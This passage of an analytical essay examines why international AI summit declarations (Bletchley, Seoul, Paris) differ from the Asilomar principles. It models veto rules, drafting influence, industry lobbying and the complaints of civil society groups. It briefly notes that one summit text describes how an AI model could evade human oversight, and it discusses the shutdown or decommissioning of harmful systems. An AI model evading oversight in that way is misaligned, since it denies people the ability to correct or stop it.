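The choice between a 90% vote and 29 vetoes matters most for phrases that few people oppose. A phrase that one in five people oppose will almost certainly fail under either rule. But if a draft contains ten phrases that each have a 3% chance of drawing an objection from any given delegation, only about four will survive 29 vetoes, even though each delegation would accept nearly all of them.

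The decision rule matters more than the number of people deciding. If the 29 parties had used Asilomar's 90% threshold, a phrase could have survived two objections, and its chance of being kept would have risen from 41% to 94%. If each of Asilomar's hundred voters had held a veto, that chance would have been only 5%. Unanimity would have defeated even a principle with 97% support at Asilomar.

The 3% figure is invented, and real governments don't decide independently. Six of the Bletchley countries belong to the EU, which was itself a party to the declaration. If those seven always took the same position, there would be only 23 separate vetoes, and a phrase would have a 50% chance of surviving. Small countries may also keep quiet about a phrase they dislike, because blocking a summit declaration would annoy several governments more powerful than their own.

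The model assumes that any objection removes a clause, so it predicts missing clauses, but governments weakened fourteen of the Asilomar principles and dropped only four. Negotiation under a veto can easily produce that result, because a delegation that dislikes a phrase usually proposes a softer one, and adding "as appropriate" is often the quickest way to satisfy that delegation.

### Why fewer vetoes did not produce a bolder text

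The Seoul Declaration is a problem for the veto explanation. Only ten countries and the EU, all rich allies or partners, had to agree to it. According to the table, a phrase with a 3% chance of drawing an objection from each party should survive 72% of the time, compared with 41% at Bletchley, so the leaders at Seoul should have been able to write more frankly about extreme risk.

The Seoul leaders' declaration refers to a "broad range of risks" but does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the most explicit of the summit texts. Only one fewer party had to agree than at Bletchley, so the number of parties can't explain why the ministers' text was so much more specific.

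The texts probably differ partly because leaders set out general aims and ministers filled in the details. The host's agenda also mattered. MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024) reports that President Yoon Suk-yeol, in his opening remarks, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI. All three appear throughout the leaders' text. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* describes the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness as the main achievement, because the British summit had focused on safety.

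Whoever prepares the first draft influences the final text, because participants can only veto what someone has proposed. A host that wants a text about growth can leave a warning about extinction out of the draft, so nobody has to veto it. The Future of Life Institute had similar influence at Asilomar, where it prepared the list that participants revised. A trade union would probably have produced a list with more about jobs and less about superintelligence, and that list might also have passed with 90% support.

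Who agrees to a text can also matter more than how many do. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but not to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so the ministers may have been freer to describe how a model could evade human oversight. But China was also absent from the Seoul leaders' declaration, which is no more candid than the Bletchley Declaration.

The updated OECD principles are another counterexample. The OECD normally works by consensus, yet its 38 members agreed in 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that threaten to cause undue harm. This is much milder than the shutdown in the Ditchley statement and includes the usual "as appropriate", but it goes further than any summit text on the subject. A large number of vetoes therefore makes strong wording less likely but doesn't rule it out when the drafters want it and have time to negotiate.

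### Two complaints about the same companies

Some critics blame industry instead. Tegmark, who attended the Seoul summit, told the Guardian that large technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, published by his Future of Life Institute, compares this to the decades of lobbying by tobacco companies.

Civil society groups had made almost the opposite complaint seven months earlier. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, describes an open letter to Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals, published two days before the Bletchley summit. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. They called the summit "a closed door event" too focused on the remote risks of systems built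 by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were more worried about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, police forces using discredited software to predict crime, and small businesses being unable to compete.

Tegmark thought companies were playing down existential risk to avoid regulation, while the letter's signatories thought the focus on it helped companies to influence regulation. The two accounts could be true of different companies, or of the same companies at different times, but they conflict as explanations of the Bletchley text.

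The evidence for Tegmark's version is mixed. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed existential risk with Sunak before he announced the summit, and at Seoul the companies' own commitments dealt with severe risks in more detail than the leaders' declaration did. Both facts are evidence against his claim that the industry was trying to distract governments from such dangers. His charge is more convincing about regulation, because every commitment companies made at Seoul was voluntary and they could interpret most of them for themselves. It also fits the Paris summit, whose text barely mentioned risk, although the change of government in Washington is a simpler explanation.

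The civil society groups were right about the agenda. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments call fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but both items on their list of future work concern frontier AI. None of the summit texts mentions dismissal by algorithm or predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that helped coordinate the letter, pointed out that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias. A summit about companies' future models gave governments a convenient way to avoid discussing those decisions.

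The groups were partly included. Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. On the summit's second day, she told government leaders and company executives at Bletchley that a few companies were at risk of becoming even more dominant over the economy and social institutions (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). The declaration was already public, so her speech could not have changed it, but the Seoul texts of the following May don't address her point directly either.

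### Governments answer to more people

The texts may differ because governments have more interests to balance than scientists do. A scientist who signs a statement doesn't have to fund it, win an election afterwards or explain to an ally why exports have stopped. Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations write about what they consider their own responsibility, so governments concentrate on growth and national competitiveness, while companies concentrate on customers and problems they can fix technically.

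Because governments issued the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the texts add concerns missing from the Asilomar list, such as innovation, national circumstances and help for developing countries. They are vaguest where a clear duty would have been against governments' interests. Restraint in an AI race could hurt their own companies, a limit on autonomous weapons could restrict their armies, and a third of research budgets would be a lot of money.

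The host also had a diplomatic interest. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* describes the Bletchley Declaration as the first international agreement that China and the United States had both signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. That depends on what counts as an agreement, since both had endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019. But if much of the declaration's value lay in having both countries sign it, it would have made sense for the host to weaken the wording to keep either of them.

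This explanation can account for almost any text, which is a weakness. Voters have an interest in avoiding catastrophe, so a government that balanced everyone's interests might be expected to write more about extreme risk than a conference of researchers did. The explanation also needs the claim that companies and security agencies have more influence over governments than the public does. Gardels makes a similar argument, that investment and national security concerns have given control of AI to its "most ambitious and least cautious" developers, and that only disinterested scientists can correct the balance.

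Some scientists, however, have interests of their own. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the Ditchley meeting, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and several heads of AI companies supported the Asilomar principles. Researchers who study extreme risks also gain funding and attention when governments take those risks seriously. That doesn't make them wrong, but people should be as suspicious of them as they are of companies.

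### Researchers disagree too

Researchers also disagree about whether to focus on present or distant dangers. Dan Weld, a professor of computer science who had signed the principles, called the idea of imminent superhuman AI a distraction from nearer problems in his comments on principle 19. The Future of Life Institute published those comments in January 2017, almost seven years before the civil society groups made much the same argument to Sunak.

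Britain's four national academies, which represent researchers in medicine, engineering, the sciences and the humanities, tried to avoid choosing between the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk. Their response to the Bletchley summit, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), calls for action on both. Tegmark also argued at Seoul that governments could deal with both. He is right that the two often don't conflict, since independent auditors could check for bias as well as dangerous capabilities. But they do compete for officials' time, which is very limited at a two-day summit.
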